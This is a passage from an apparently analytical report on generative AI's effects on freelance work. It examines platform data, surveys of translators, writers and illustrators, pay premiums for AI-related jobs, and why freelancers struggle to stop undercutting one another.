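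The companies' estimates of time saved need similar caution. Independent workers told MBO Partners that AI saved them nine hours a week, and freelancers told Fiverr it saved them 8.1. In the national tracker, estimated savings equal 2.2% of all working hours, which is about two hours in a 40-hour week even if all the savings go to the 45% who use AI. Freelancers who mostly write or design may well save more than that, but all these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit when clients think of freelancers as fast and skilled with AI.

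### Better work and fewer dull tasks

Many freelancers use AI for reasons unrelated to keeping up. In the survey by Imteyaz and colleagues, respondents mentioned benefits 124 times and problems 110 times. Besides learning, 29 people mentioned speed, 25 better quality, 24 help with ideas and 16 the chance to offer new services. Meem Jahan, a student in Hasan's study who builds websites, has ChatGPT write about 40% of her code. It produces the standard parts, and she edits them and adds the colours and pictures.

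AI also gives freelancers somewhere to ask basic questions. Freelancers often hesitate to teach people who might bid against them, and one freelancer interviewed by Imteyaz and colleagues said he would share specialised knowledge with a competitor only if the competitor shared some in return. A chatbot's answer may be wrong, but a freelancer can ask it without revealing to a rival what she plans to offer next.

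Not all users expect their market to shrink. More than half of the independent workers in MBO Partners' survey said AI was creating opportunities with new clients, and only 5% strongly believed that their jobs were at risk within three years. More than half of Hasan's 16 participants said AI was replacing freelance work, but most thought the danger was to other people. MBO Partners asked people about their own jobs, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

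Some of these benefits last longer than others once rivals have AI too. Better quality wins Ana more work only until Ben's work also improves. Clients then get better work for the same money or less. A new service gives her an advantage until others copy it, though it can also bring in work nobody was buying before. Relief from tedious work lasts, because AI still writes Ana's standard code when Ben uses it too. A freelancer who cares mostly about that relief could be glad to have AI even if it has lowered her income.

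## Who loses most, and which freelance work is growing?

Beginners and established freelancers both seem to be losing from AI. Beginners find fewer small jobs to start on, while established freelancers find it harder to charge much more than a beginner. Studies disagree about which group loses more, partly because they measure different things. Mobile apps, video and projects that involve AI are taking a larger share of the work on Upwork. AI-related projects are bigger than others but pay almost the same per hour.

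### How both groups can lose at once

Suppose clients on a small platform buy 100 simple jobs from beginners at $50 each and 20 harder jobs from experienced freelancers at $600 each. Clients then start doing 60 of the simple jobs with AI. AI also helps beginners do the harder jobs better, so the experienced freelancers have to cut their price to $450 to keep that work.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change in income |
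|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100 jobs, $5,000 | 40 jobs, $2,000 | −60% |
| Experienced freelancers | 20 jobs, $12,000 | 20 jobs, $9,000 | −25% |

Each group has lost $3,000, but a study that counted jobs would show only the beginners' loss, and a study of fees would show only the experienced freelancers' loss.

In studies that follow individual freelancers, established ones tend to lose more. Hui and colleagues found that top earners lost slightly more, and wrote for Brookings that the harm was especially pronounced among experienced freelancers who charged higher prices. Siddiq and Zhang found that a strong record had become less of an advantage. But such studies can miss the beginners who were hurt most. Siddiq and Zhang's, for example, leaves out everyone who joined after 2022.

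Job posts give a better view of openings for beginners, because a missing opening shows up as a missing post.

### Work AI can replace and work it can speed up

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied more than three million job posts on a large, unnamed platform, with data up to September 2023. They grouped the posts into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for, such as blog writing or German translation, then sorted the clusters into three types.

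Work is substitutable if a person without expertise could use a language model to do it about as well as an expert. It is complementary if it still takes an expert, but a model could at least halve the time she needs. All other work counts as unaffected. The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest labels based on what ChatGPT could do when it came out, and changed the ones they disagreed with. They classified 12 clusters of work as substitutable, 59 as complementary and 45 as unaffected.

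After ChatGPT's release, posts in substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to unaffected ones. Complementary work showed no significant change overall. The paper calculates a 7% fall in substitutable posts on their own by adding the 17% rise in unaffected work to the 24% relative fall. These changes should be multiplied instead (1.17 × 0.76), which leaves 89% of the original posts, a fall of about 11%.

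Demand fell much more for some kinds of writing than for others. Job posts for "about us" pages fell by 59%, for property descriptions and other real-estate writing by 52%, and for blog content by 20%. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well, fared better. Demand for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and demand for machine learning grew by 24% or 29% (the paper gives both figures). These results for individual job clusters are less reliable than the overall result, because some clusters were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT.

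The losses were largest in short jobs. Posts for substitutable work lasting up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to similar jobs in unaffected work. For longer jobs, the estimated falls shrank as job length increased, from 13% to 11% to 6%, but none was statistically significant. This fits the idea that clients start by doing small, self-contained jobs themselves, but it doesn't show that long jobs were safe.

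Teutloff and colleagues also report no significant change in clients' budgets, and conclude that clients were buying less work at the same price. But they estimated that budgets for substitutable work fell by about 12%, a result that only just missed statistical significance, so prices may well have dropped too.

### Did demand for beginners fall?

Clients on the platform could request a novice freelancer at a low price, an intermediate one, or an experienced one at a higher price. In complementary work, posts for novices fell by 15% relative to novice posts in unaffected work, while posts for the other two levels hardly changed. In substitutable work, posts fell at every level. They fell by 17% for novices and 26% for the most experienced, but that difference could be due to chance.

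The result for novices seems odd, since several experiments have found that AI helps beginners most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI also helps a client's own junior staff. A marketing assistant who can fix the company website with ChatGPT doesn't need to hire a beginner to do it.

But the paper's summary that demand for novices declined is misleading, because the table adds up its estimates to show how the number of posts changed within each type of work without subtracting the change in unaffected work.

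| Level the client asked for | Unaffected work | Complementary work | Substitutable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
| Experienced | +19% | +14% | −12% |

Posts for novices rose in all three types. The method shows a loss only because they rose much faster in unaffected work. If clients wanted more cheap help in unaffected work for a reason other than AI, such as tighter budgets, the method would wrongly count the gap as an effect of AI. Posts for experienced people did fall in writing and translation.

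All of this happened in ChatGPT's first nine months or so. The picture for beginners looks worse in more recent data.

### Small and entry-level jobs in 2026

Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said on the company's first-quarter 2026 earnings call that faster AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 and below since late February (MarketBeat, *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). She also said that instability and concerns about war had slowed larger contracts. Brown described AI's overall effect on the company as "marginally a net headwind", according to Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

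Upwork estimates that AI automation threatens about 10% of client spending on its marketplace, according to Barchart's *UPWK Q1 Deep Dive*. The share of jobs at risk is probably much higher, because the threatened jobs are small. *The Upwork market in Q2 2026* (Ovcharenko, 2026) reports 448,118 job posts between April and June. About a third were fixed-price jobs under $500, and half of those had a budget below $75.

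Beginners seem to be losing openings fastest, according to figures from the data firm Vollna cited by 虎嗅网. Entry-level posts made up nearly 15% of all Upwork posts in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they fell from 106,485 to 75,268 (29.3%), while the whole market fell by 19.1%. 虎嗅网 doesn't say which earlier period those falls are measured from. Some of the drop from 15% could also be a return to normal, since only 8% to 12% of posts on the platform Teutloff and colleagues studied were for novices.

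Ovcharenko found the opposite pattern. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, posts for experts fell by 19.1% and entry-level posts by 10.9%. The number of fixed-price jobs over $5,000 fell by 18.8%, while the number under $100 fell by 12.2%, the smallest drop of any price band. The median budget for jobs under $500 fell by only 28 cents, so clients were posting fewer small jobs but offering about the same for each.

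The two sets of figures may both be right. Ovcharenko compared one quarter with the next, so seasonal changes could affect the result. Upwork dates the damage to small contracts from late February, so the earlier quarter already included more than a month of it. The war and the economy could then explain why large jobs fell faster in spring. His company, GigRadar, sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs, but that isn't an obvious reason for it to favour either answer.

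Ovcharenko argues that the economy matters more than AI, because posts by clients fell by 31% in France and 18% in Britain but rose by 6% in Pakistan. That is reasonable evidence for an economic cause, but it doesn't rule out AI, since clients in richer countries may have adopted AI sooner and many of them can afford better tools.

Results from Fiverr support Upwork's account. Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9% in the year to mid-2026, while the number of clients completing projects worth $1,000 or more rose by 13%, according to 虎嗅网. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork's clients spent a record average of $5,230 each, up 5%, even though its revenue fell by 2%. This average rises when small clients leave, even if nobody spends more.

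These figures make it likely that AI is removing small jobs faster than large ones. When a small job disappears, a beginner loses both the $75 and the rating that might have won her the next job. By 2024, clients on Freelancer.com had come to value reputation more, just as small jobs were becoming easier to do with AI.

New kinds of freelance work don't replace much of the work being lost. Among AI-related posts in Upwork's IT and networking category, about 4% were for entry-level freelancers and nearly 47% were for experts, according to 虎嗅网. One Upwork client offering $1,000 for an automation project in September 2026 wanted at least two years' experience with a specific tool.

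Clients are also offering established freelancers less in some fields. Vollna found that the top hourly rate clients typically offered experts fell by about $5 between 2024 and 2025 for writing, design, and sales and marketing work. These figures are advertised budgets, not earnings.

### Changing fields or bidding for bigger jobs

In *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (2026), Yiu, Seamans, Raj and Liu compared freelancers on a large platform whose skills were more exposed to AI with those whose skills were less exposed. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and directed more of their bids towards higher-value contracts.

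Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to do any of this, and less likely to cut back their bidding. The researchers think this is because they have more to give up. A legal translator with 15 years of experience who switched to video editing would be starting again, while someone who has translated for six months would lose little. If that is right, the most skilled freelancers are the most likely to stay in a field where their skills are losing value.

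Freelancers who bid for bigger contracts don't necessarily win them, and the shift towards those bids may not have been deliberate. Suppose a freelancer bids on every suitable job she sees, 60 of them small and 40 large. If half of the small jobs disappear, large jobs rise from 40% to 57% of her bids, although she hasn't changed her strategy.

Earlier versions of this research had a different emphasis. In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) reported that freelancers facing more competition went after lower-value jobs, and that those in fields where demand had fallen changed fields or left the platform. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported that skilled freelancers in particular bid for fewer jobs over $1,000.

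The two versions could both be right, because they group people differently. The earlier one separates fields that lost clients from fields that gained rivals, while the published one compares people by their exposure to AI. For example, someone in a crowded field such as software might bid lower while an exposed copywriter bids higher. But the main finding about the value of bids changed so much with the method that it is weaker evidence than the finding that people left exposed fields.

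Knowledge at Wharton also reports that established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release. That figure probably overstates AI's effect, because the researchers picked people who were already active before the release, and some of them would have found a job or lost interest over the following year anyway.

### Which categories are growing on Upwork?

Chin and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork provide the most detailed recent evidence on where demand is going. They sorted about 36,900 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories of work. The table shows some of the results.

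| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 points |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 points |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | +0.11 points |
| Corporate and contract law | 3.9% | 1.3% | +0.49 points |
| Graphic and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 points |
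| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 points |
| Mobile development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +2.27 points |

Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, 43 of 63 categories either had heavy ChatGPT use and lost Upwork share, or had light use and gained share. If use and share were unrelated, roughly half would probably fit this pattern by chance, so the two seem to be connected.

The 20 exceptions show how loose the connection is. Contract law grew over the past year even though people often ask ChatGPT about it. Someone who drafts a lease with ChatGPT may still want a lawyer to read it. The 14 categories that lost share despite light ChatGPT use may have lost it to other AI tools. The sample covers only individual consumer accounts, so it would miss a firm that builds its website with a specialised coding agent. But it also includes personal requests, and most people who ask ChatGPT for a wedding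 speech would never have hired a writer.

A growing share of job posts doesn't always mean more work. Between early 2025 and early 2026, video and animation's share of posts rose by 16% and mobile development's by 41%. If the 19.1% fall in total posts that Vollna found covers the same year, the number of video and animation posts fell by about 6%, less than the overall fall, while mobile development posts rose by about 14%.

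### Bigger projects at the same hourly rate

Chin and colleagues then compared AI-related posts with other posts. A post counts as AI-related if the client wants AI skills, requires AI tools, or needs someone to improve AI output. The adjusted figures below compare posts in the same month and category of work.

| | Difference for AI-related work | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | +70% | +52% |
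| Posted hourly rate | +9% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | | +41% |

The 52% difference mainly reflects more work per project, rather than higher pay for people who learn AI. A fixed budget covers the whole project, so it goes up if there is more to do. The evidence for this comes from hourly contracts, which separate the price from the amount of work.

An ordinary contract of 20 hours at $40 an hour is worth $800. The AI-related equivalent would be about 28 hours at $40.60, worth about $1,145. That is 43% more, not far from the 52% gap in fixed budgets, and nearly all of the increase comes from the extra hours.

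Larger contracts can still help a freelancer by reducing the unpaid time she spends looking for work. If winning each contract takes three unpaid hours, her effective hourly pay is about $35 on the ordinary contract and $37 on the AI-related one. But a Freelancer.com study cited by 虎嗅网 found that projects involving generative AI attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. If winning the AI-related contract took 1.88 times as many unpaid hours, her hourly pay on it would drop to about $34, slightly less than on the ordinary contract.

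These comparisons are between job posts, so they don't show how a particular freelancer's income changes after starting AI-related work. The posted rate is the middle of the range a client offers, and the count of hours includes only contracts that led to paid work.

The reason the projects are bigger isn't entirely clear. AI-related posts include an average of 3.35 different tasks, compared with 3.19 for other posts. That 5% difference is too small to explain much of the gap in budgets, so the individual tasks must usually be larger or harder. Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper production may encourage clients to try more versions or attempt more ambitious work.

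Clients also combine tasks in less familiar ways. For every pair of tasks in the same post, the researchers checked how often clients had asked for both together before generative AI. Rare pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in others. Almost all the rare pairs in AI-related posts joined two tasks that had each been common on its own. For example, a client might want AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics. A freelancer who can do only one of these would have to learn the others or find a partner.

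AI-related work is growing, and since 2023 it has spread to more kinds of task. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% to 17.8% of the tasks in AI-related posts, while video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation gained share. AI-generated writing also lost share, presumably because clients can easily produce it themselves.

Both companies benefit if freelancers and clients believe that AI leads to bigger projects. But the report also includes the 1.5% figure, which is much less favorable than the pay premium Upwork usually advertises.

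### What Upwork's pay premium includes

Upwork put the hourly pay premium for AI work at more than 40% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. Much of the gap between these figures and the 1.5% difference in posted rates probably comes from the kinds of work being compared, since AI work is more common in fields such as software, where rates are high anyway. The difference in posted rates also falls, from 9% to 1.5%, when the comparison is within the same category.

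Experience may account for more of it. Kelly Monahan, then head of Upwork's research institute, said in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* that the gains typically went to people who already had experience in the field. A machine-learning expert who adds generative AI to her services was probably already earning more than average. The measures also differ, because Upwork's premium is based on what freelancers earned and the 1.5% on what clients offered.

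虎嗅网 describes one of Upwork's success stories. Marcus Grimm, who has worked in marketing automation for more than 20 years, used AI to cut his time per client from ten hours a week to five. He went from about four clients to eight and raised his rate by 20% for some new ones. He still works about 40 hours a week, so even if every client paid the higher rate, his income would rise by only 20%, and each client would pay 40% less than before. Grimm did well because he could find four more clients, which is much easier with a 20-year reputation.

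### More AI contracts, but less for each one?

In one category of AI-related work, generative AI and creative production, contracts are multiplying while pay per contract falls. Upwork reports that earnings per contract there fell 13%, but this doesn't apply to AI-related work as a whole. Upwork thinks simpler AI jobs may pay less as more people do them.

It contrasts this with what it calls AI-augmented professional services, in which experts use AI within an established field. That work "grew 72% in volume with earnings rising 22%". Upwork doesn't specify whether the 22% refers to earnings per contract or to the category's total earnings. If it's per contract, total earnings more than doubled. If it's the total, earnings per contract fell by 29%, which would be worse than in the creative category.

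Earnings from skills with AI in their names rose by 109% in 2025, compared with 23% for the other skills in *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026). Earnings from AI video generation and editing rose by 329%. The authors work for Upwork, and they counted only work for American clients. Some of the growth may come from new labels, since a client who used to ask for video editing may now ask for AI video editing.

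AI-related work is still a small part of the market. According to Barchart, it made up 8% of spending on Upwork in the first quarter of 2026, after growing by more than 40% in a year. If other spending had stayed the same, that growth would have raised total spending by a little over 2%. By the second quarter, annual growth had slowed to about 22%, according to PYMNTS. AI-related work is too small to make up for large losses elsewhere on the platform, and some of it is fixing what AI has produced.

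Experienced programmers have gained a little. Upwork told Axios in 2025 that freelancers who use coding for at least a quarter of their work were earning 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. American consumer prices rose by about 8% over that time, so the real increase was small.

### How young employees compare

Beginners in ordinary jobs may be having a similar experience. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment in that group was 19% below that of their peers, mostly because firms were hiring fewer people rather than laying more off (Yanakiev, 2026).

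This resembles a client who stops posting small jobs. But being young isn't the same as being new to freelancing. A 45-year-old translator who joins Upwork after losing her job starts with no ratings, while a 24-year-old designer may already have 200.

Experienced employees also have more protection than experienced freelancers. A firm can seldom cut a senior copywriter's salary just because a junior using AI has become almost as good, but a client can offer a senior freelancer less for the next article or hire the junior instead. AI might therefore affect employees mainly by reducing openings for young people, while freelancers face both fewer openings and pressure on experts' fees.

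British figures raise some doubt about whether beginners are being affected more than experienced workers. *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK*, published by the British government, reports that entry-level hiring was falling in step with all hiring, which was down 14% in the year to April 2026. Some of the largest falls were in roles where AI has become more capable, but firms were cutting back on experienced people in those roles too. Frank and colleagues found that exposed occupations in the United States were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, which is another reason not to blame AI for the whole American gap.

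## How afraid are freelancers of losing work, and is the fear borne out?

Most creative freelancers who answer surveys expect AI to leave them with less work or lower pay, and a large minority say it already has. Hiring records support these fears most strongly for writers and translators. The records are mixed for illustrators, and hardly any exist for novelists or voice actors. Worried freelancers have changed some habits, but nobody has shown that fear makes them accept lower fees.

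### Lost work, lost income and expected loss

Surveys ask whether AI will replace an occupation, whether the respondent expects to lose her own work, whether she has already lost some, and whether her income has fallen. Headlines often merge these four questions, but one person can answer them differently. A 60-year-old translator might think AI will replace most translators within 20 years, but expect to keep working until she retires. If she hasn't lost a client, but two now pay her less to correct machine drafts, she would answer yes about the occupation, no about her own future, no about lost work and yes about income.

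The Society of Authors, a British professional body for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. It received 787 responses, according to The Bookseller. The survey's figures in the table come from the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* and Publishers Weekly.

Clementine Collett of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists between February and May 2025 (University of Cambridge, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*). For *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 1,190 writers and editors outside fiction, of whom 806 freelanced or worked in agencies of ten people or fewer. He asked those 806, "How has AI changed demand for your work as a writing professional?" and how AI had affected their income.

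| Group | What they expect | Lost work or demand | Lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| British translators, January 2024 | 77% expect AI to hurt their income | 36% | 43% |
| British illustrators, January 2024 | 78% expect AI to hurt their income | 26% | 37% |
| British novelists, early 2025 | 85% expect AI to hurt their income | | 39% |
| Freelance writers and editors, 2025 | 73% expect fewer opportunities for writers | 45% | 40% |

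More of the British translators and illustrators reported losing income than losing work. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of translators and 11% of illustrators lost income without losing a commission, presumably because clients paid them less.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), 51% of the novelists surveyed thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% had lost income. The median British author earned only £7,000 from writing in 2022, and many novelists also do copywriting or translation, which Collett says are "rapidly drying up". Some of the lost income may therefore have come from this other work, not from readers switching to AI novels. Collett also mentions competition from AI-generated books, including imitations that appear online under real authors' names.

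The British figures for translators and illustrators are older than they often appear. *Brave New World?*, a report that five British creative organisations published in January 2026, gives the same percentages for lost work as the Society's 2024 survey. It combines surveys from 2023 to 2025, according to The Stage. It also reports that AI has reduced the earnings of 86% of the authors surveyed, more than twice Collett's figure for novelists. Authors include many people besides novelists, but such a wide gap probably has a lot to do with who chose to answer the surveys.

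Bernoff also found that 43% of writers and editors knew someone who had lost a job to AI. That figure is a poor measure of how many jobs were lost, because many respondents may know the same laid-off editor. Among those who worked for larger organisations, only 10% said their employer had laid off writers because of AI.

In each group in the table, far more people expect a loss than report one. The gap was even wider in the Freelance League of Japan's survey, where 89% saw AI as a serious threat to their livelihood and 12% had lost income to it. The Queen Mary Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings* reports that British creative workers also predicted worse effects than they had experienced. The project behind it reached 335 people through workshops and surveys with four unions in 2024, according to the Institute for the Future of Work.

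Freelancers' fear of losing work could still prove right even if the losses haven't happened yet. AI has improved so quickly at real freelance projects that freelancers can reasonably expect more disruption than they have seen so far.

### Why employees may worry less

Employees report far fewer losses. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, commissioned by a sociologist, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). But losing a job is a much bigger event than losing some work. A freelancer who loses one of 12 clients to a chatbot has lost work, while an employee who hands a twelfth of her tasks to a chatbot still has her job.

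Some employees didn't expect much disruption, such as the American knowledge workers in workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues (2024). These workers, who came from seven industries including law, journalism and software development, did worry that AI would worsen existing trends, such as the loss of skill in their jobs.

The contrast with Hasan's Bangladeshi freelancers may be partly due to their self-employment, since a freelancer who stops doing menial tasks loses the fees for them, while an employee usually keeps her salary. But the two groups also lived in different countries, and Hasan interviewed his in 2025, when AI was much more capable than at the time of the workshops.

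By then, employees had become more anxious, or at least were willing to say they were anxious. Anthropic (2025) had its AI model Claude interview 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future, and 41% said they felt secure and considered human skills irreplaceable. Anthropic recruited them through websites that pay for small online tasks, and people who dislike AI may have been less willing to be interviewed by it. The result therefore can't show how much opinion had changed since the workshops.

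### Who answers the surveys

Associations' surveys of their members probably overstate losses. Someone who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it than someone whose year was normal. If a share *p* of members have lost work and they are *r* times as likely to respond as the others, the share of respondents reporting a loss will be

*p*′ = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

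If 15% of members have lost work and they are three times as likely to respond to a survey as other members, about 35% of respondents will report a loss, which is close to what the Society of Authors found among translators. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the bias could easily have been that large, because the number of responses equalled only about 6% of the Society's 12,500 members.

The associations also campaign for tighter rules on AI, and high figures help their case. One of their most striking figures, an average loss of £34,900 per person, appears to come from only 29 photographers. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports it from an Association of Photographers survey that drew about 600 responses from some 3,000 members. The article gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but the dollar figure shows that the total should be about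 £1.012 million, and dividing that by £34,900 gives 29.

Respondents may also blame AI for work they lost for other reasons, since clients rarely explain why they have stopped sending work. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* describes a Belgian survey of 114 members of a translators' association. Just over a third had lower turnover in 2024 than in 2023, but only one in three of those, or about 12% of all respondents, attributed the fall to AI. Almost as many translators saw their turnover rise as saw it fall.

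Surveys can understate losses too, because people who have left the trade seldom answer them. If AI took some work from 300 of 1,000 illustrators and 100 of those 300 quit, a survey of the remaining 900 would show that 22% had lost work, when the true share was 30%. Surveys also miss beginners who never found a first client, and who would have no lost work to report even if they were asked.

The people who answer surveys tend to be well established. In Bernoff's survey, the average age was 51 and the median income was $91,200. In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take part in the research for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. Of those who said how long they had worked, nearly half had more than 20 years' experience and only 2.2% had two years or less.

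These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. The members' surveys are good evidence that many freelancers have lost work, but they don't give a reliable count.

### Translators and writers

Translators' reports of lost work fit the measured decline fairly well. The percentages can look inconsistent because the survey counts translators who lost work, while platform data track the number of contracts. If 36% of translators each lost a quarter of their work, the total would fall by 9%. Siddiq and Zhang estimated that translators' contracts on Upwork fell by 9.6% in the year to March 2026, relative to work that AI affects less. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the survey is older and many of the Society's members translate books, which publishers seldom commission through Upwork.

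Some publishers have begun replacing literary translators with AI, as translators feared. In October 2023, only about 10% of some 1,500 European literary translators said a client had ever asked them to correct a machine translation, according to CEATL (2024), the European council of literary translators' associations. In January 2026, Harlequin's French division stopped using many of its in-house translators and switched to AI with freelance post-editors, Publishers Weekly reports. Freelancers may have gained post-editing work there, but it usually pays less than translation. Some uses of AI translation don't take work from a person. For example, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis said it would use AI for books with too small an audience to justify paying a translator.

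The evidence so far doesn't support the fear that AI will replace translators altogether. Clients were still hiring translators on Upwork in 2026, and agencies still paid people to correct machine output.

For writers, the platform data look worse than the surveys. Vollna found a 32% fall in Upwork's writing projects, while 45% of the freelancers in Bernoff's survey reported reduced demand. To match Vollna's figure, that 45% would have had to lose about 71% of their work on average, assuming the others lost nothing. Most probably lost much less. Experienced writers with their own clients seem better protected than people who rely on a platform, so Bernoff's results are a poor guide to how beginners are doing.

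In ProCopywriters' February 2026 survey, the share of British copywriters who rated their concern about AI at seven or more out of ten had nearly doubled in two years. Over the same period, the median freelance day rate rose 10%, before adjusting for inflation, to £440. ProCopywriters says clients are paying more for strategy.

The fear of losing work can be justified even when day rates rise. A copywriter who used to work 12 days a month at £400 and now works ten at £440 earns £4,400 a month, down from £4,800. The median rate will also rise if the cheapest copywriters give up, even if nobody else charges more. Still, the figures are some evidence against a general collapse in what experienced British copywriters can charge.

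### Illustrators, photographers, novelists and voice actors

The gap between fear and measured effects is wider for illustrators. The platform studies disagree about whether image generators reduced demand for design work. The platform categories also match the people in the surveys poorly, because illustrating children's books is very different work from designing logos. In one survey result, 22% of Japanese visual creators said AI had reduced their income, which is too many to dismiss but far from enough to show that AI is replacing the occupation.

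In the Association of Photographers' survey, 58% said they had lost work to AI, yet respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year. These could both be true if photographers replaced cheap jobs with better-paid ones, if a few very successful members pulled up the average, or if members who had done badly left the association. One client, a creative director, told Anthropic that he no longer hires a product photographer he used to pay $2,000 a day, but this is a single case.

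No equivalent records exist for novels. Most of the novelists Collett surveyed have traditional publishers, so job posts for fiction on a freelance platform would not show whether those publishers were buying fewer books from them. Two thirds of all her respondents, including agents and publishing staff, considered romance writers "extremely threatened". The novelists' side work is easier to assess, and demand for copywriting and translation has fallen on the big platforms.

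The evidence on voice acting is thinner still. Anthropic also interviewed 125 creative professionals, mostly writers and visual artists, and found economic anxiety throughout. One voice actor said that "certain sectors of voice acting have essentially died", giving industrial voice work as an example. This is plausible, since synthetic voices can narrate a safety video or training course well enough for many clients. Demirci and colleagues found only a small early fall in job posts for audio services, but a collapse in one kind of voice work would not show up in such a broad category.

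Programmers may not be worried enough about AI. Demand for programming fell early on some platforms, so the web developer who told Hasan that AI was hurting other fields may have underestimated the risk to his own. But one interview can't show what programmers in general believe.

### Does fear change what freelancers do?

Fear could lower fees even if AI took no work, because a freelancer who expects to be replaced may accept a bad offer. The surveys don't show this happening. IPSE, a British association for self-employed people, reports that 15% of the self-employed had cut their day rates in the past 12 months. It blames low business confidence, which leads clients to pause projects and push rates down. In a survey by The Accountancy Partnership, 14.5% of creative freelancers had taken lower-paid work, according to Decision Marketing's *Freelancers feeling the pain as stress and anxiety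 soar*. Communicate's *Creative freelancers report rising stress as AI anxiety and budget cuts bite* reports that about half named clients' budget cuts as the biggest negative influence on their work in 2025. Neither survey links the lower pay to AI, and the copywriters raised their rates as they became more worried.

Many freelancers use AI despite wishing it didn't exist. In the copywriters' survey, 74% used generative AI and 64% said they would erase it from the world if they could, so at least 38% did both. One artist told Anthropic they might have to start selling AI-generated work just to keep up with the market. The share of copywriters who would erase AI rose from the year before, but the size of the increase is uncertain because ProCopywriters gives the earlier figure as 54% on its results page and 45% in its announcement.

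Training is a common response. Quebec's translators most often mentioned specialising and further training as ways to sustain their careers. British copywriters' spending on training, however, has been flat for three years, and three quarters spend less than £500 a year. They may be learning in unpaid time instead, as many of the freelancers surveyed by Imteyaz and colleagues do.

Some photographers appear to be hiding their work. The number of pictures visible on the websites of Association of Photographers members fell by 46%, which the association thinks is mostly due to fear that AI companies will copy the pictures. Hiding them could lose photographers work, because clients also use those websites to choose whom to hire.

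Many freelancers consider giving up their careers because of AI, but the surveys don't show how many do. A quarter of the writers and editors Bernoff surveyed had considered it. The share was similar among the most advanced AI users (22%) and nonusers (24%), even though 57% of the advanced users and only 3% of nonusers thought AI was good for the profession. Disliking AI therefore seems largely unrelated to thinking about quitting.

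In Quebec, 29% of the 197 translators who answered the question were thinking of leaving because of AI. About 110 others answered the opening questions but not this one. The share would be 19% if none of them were thinking of leaving and 55% if all of them were. Some of the translators with more than 20 years' experience would presumably have retired soon anyway. One interpreter had gone beyond thinking about leaving and told Anthropic about preparing for a new trade, possibly by taking a diploma.

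Fewer people may also be entering freelance work. Only 5% of employed copywriters were considering going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier surveys. Fear of AI may be one reason, but pay is another, since the median employed copywriter earned £48,000 and the median freelancer £33,000.

Students may also lose work placements. Of 48 Quebec translators in a position to supervise placements, 23 said AI had made them less willing or no longer willing to do so, while seven had become more willing. The question didn't cover their reasons, but some may doubt that their students have a future in translation, and others may have too little work left to share.

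## Can freelancers stop undercutting one another?

Freelancers can rarely stop undercutting by agreeing on prices. Anyone who breaks the agreement wins work, newcomers aren't bound by it, and competition law may treat it as a cartel. A platform can enforce a minimum rate, which raised hourly pay in a large experiment. But a minimum rate also moves work away from the workers who charge the least, and clients can now turn to AI instead of paying more.

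### Why price agreements break down

Suppose ten designers agree to charge at least $50 for a logo, and each sells two a month and earns $100. If one drops her price to $40 and wins five jobs, she earns $200, while the others earn about $83 each. If they all follow her, each earns $80. The incentive is the same as in the game about adopting AI. The unwritten $5 minimum for logos that Hasan heard about in Bangladesh has already collapsed.

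Ten designers who know one another might keep to an agreed minimum price, because anyone who undercut the others could lose their referrals. Such an agreement is much harder to keep on a global platform. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied one platform's records from 2008 to 2010. In an average month, 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs, and clients hired 1,100 of them. If nine in ten applicants had kept to an agreed minimum, the other 1,660 would still have outnumbered the people hired. Freelancers in London and Dhaka would also struggle to agree on a minimum, because their living costs are so different.

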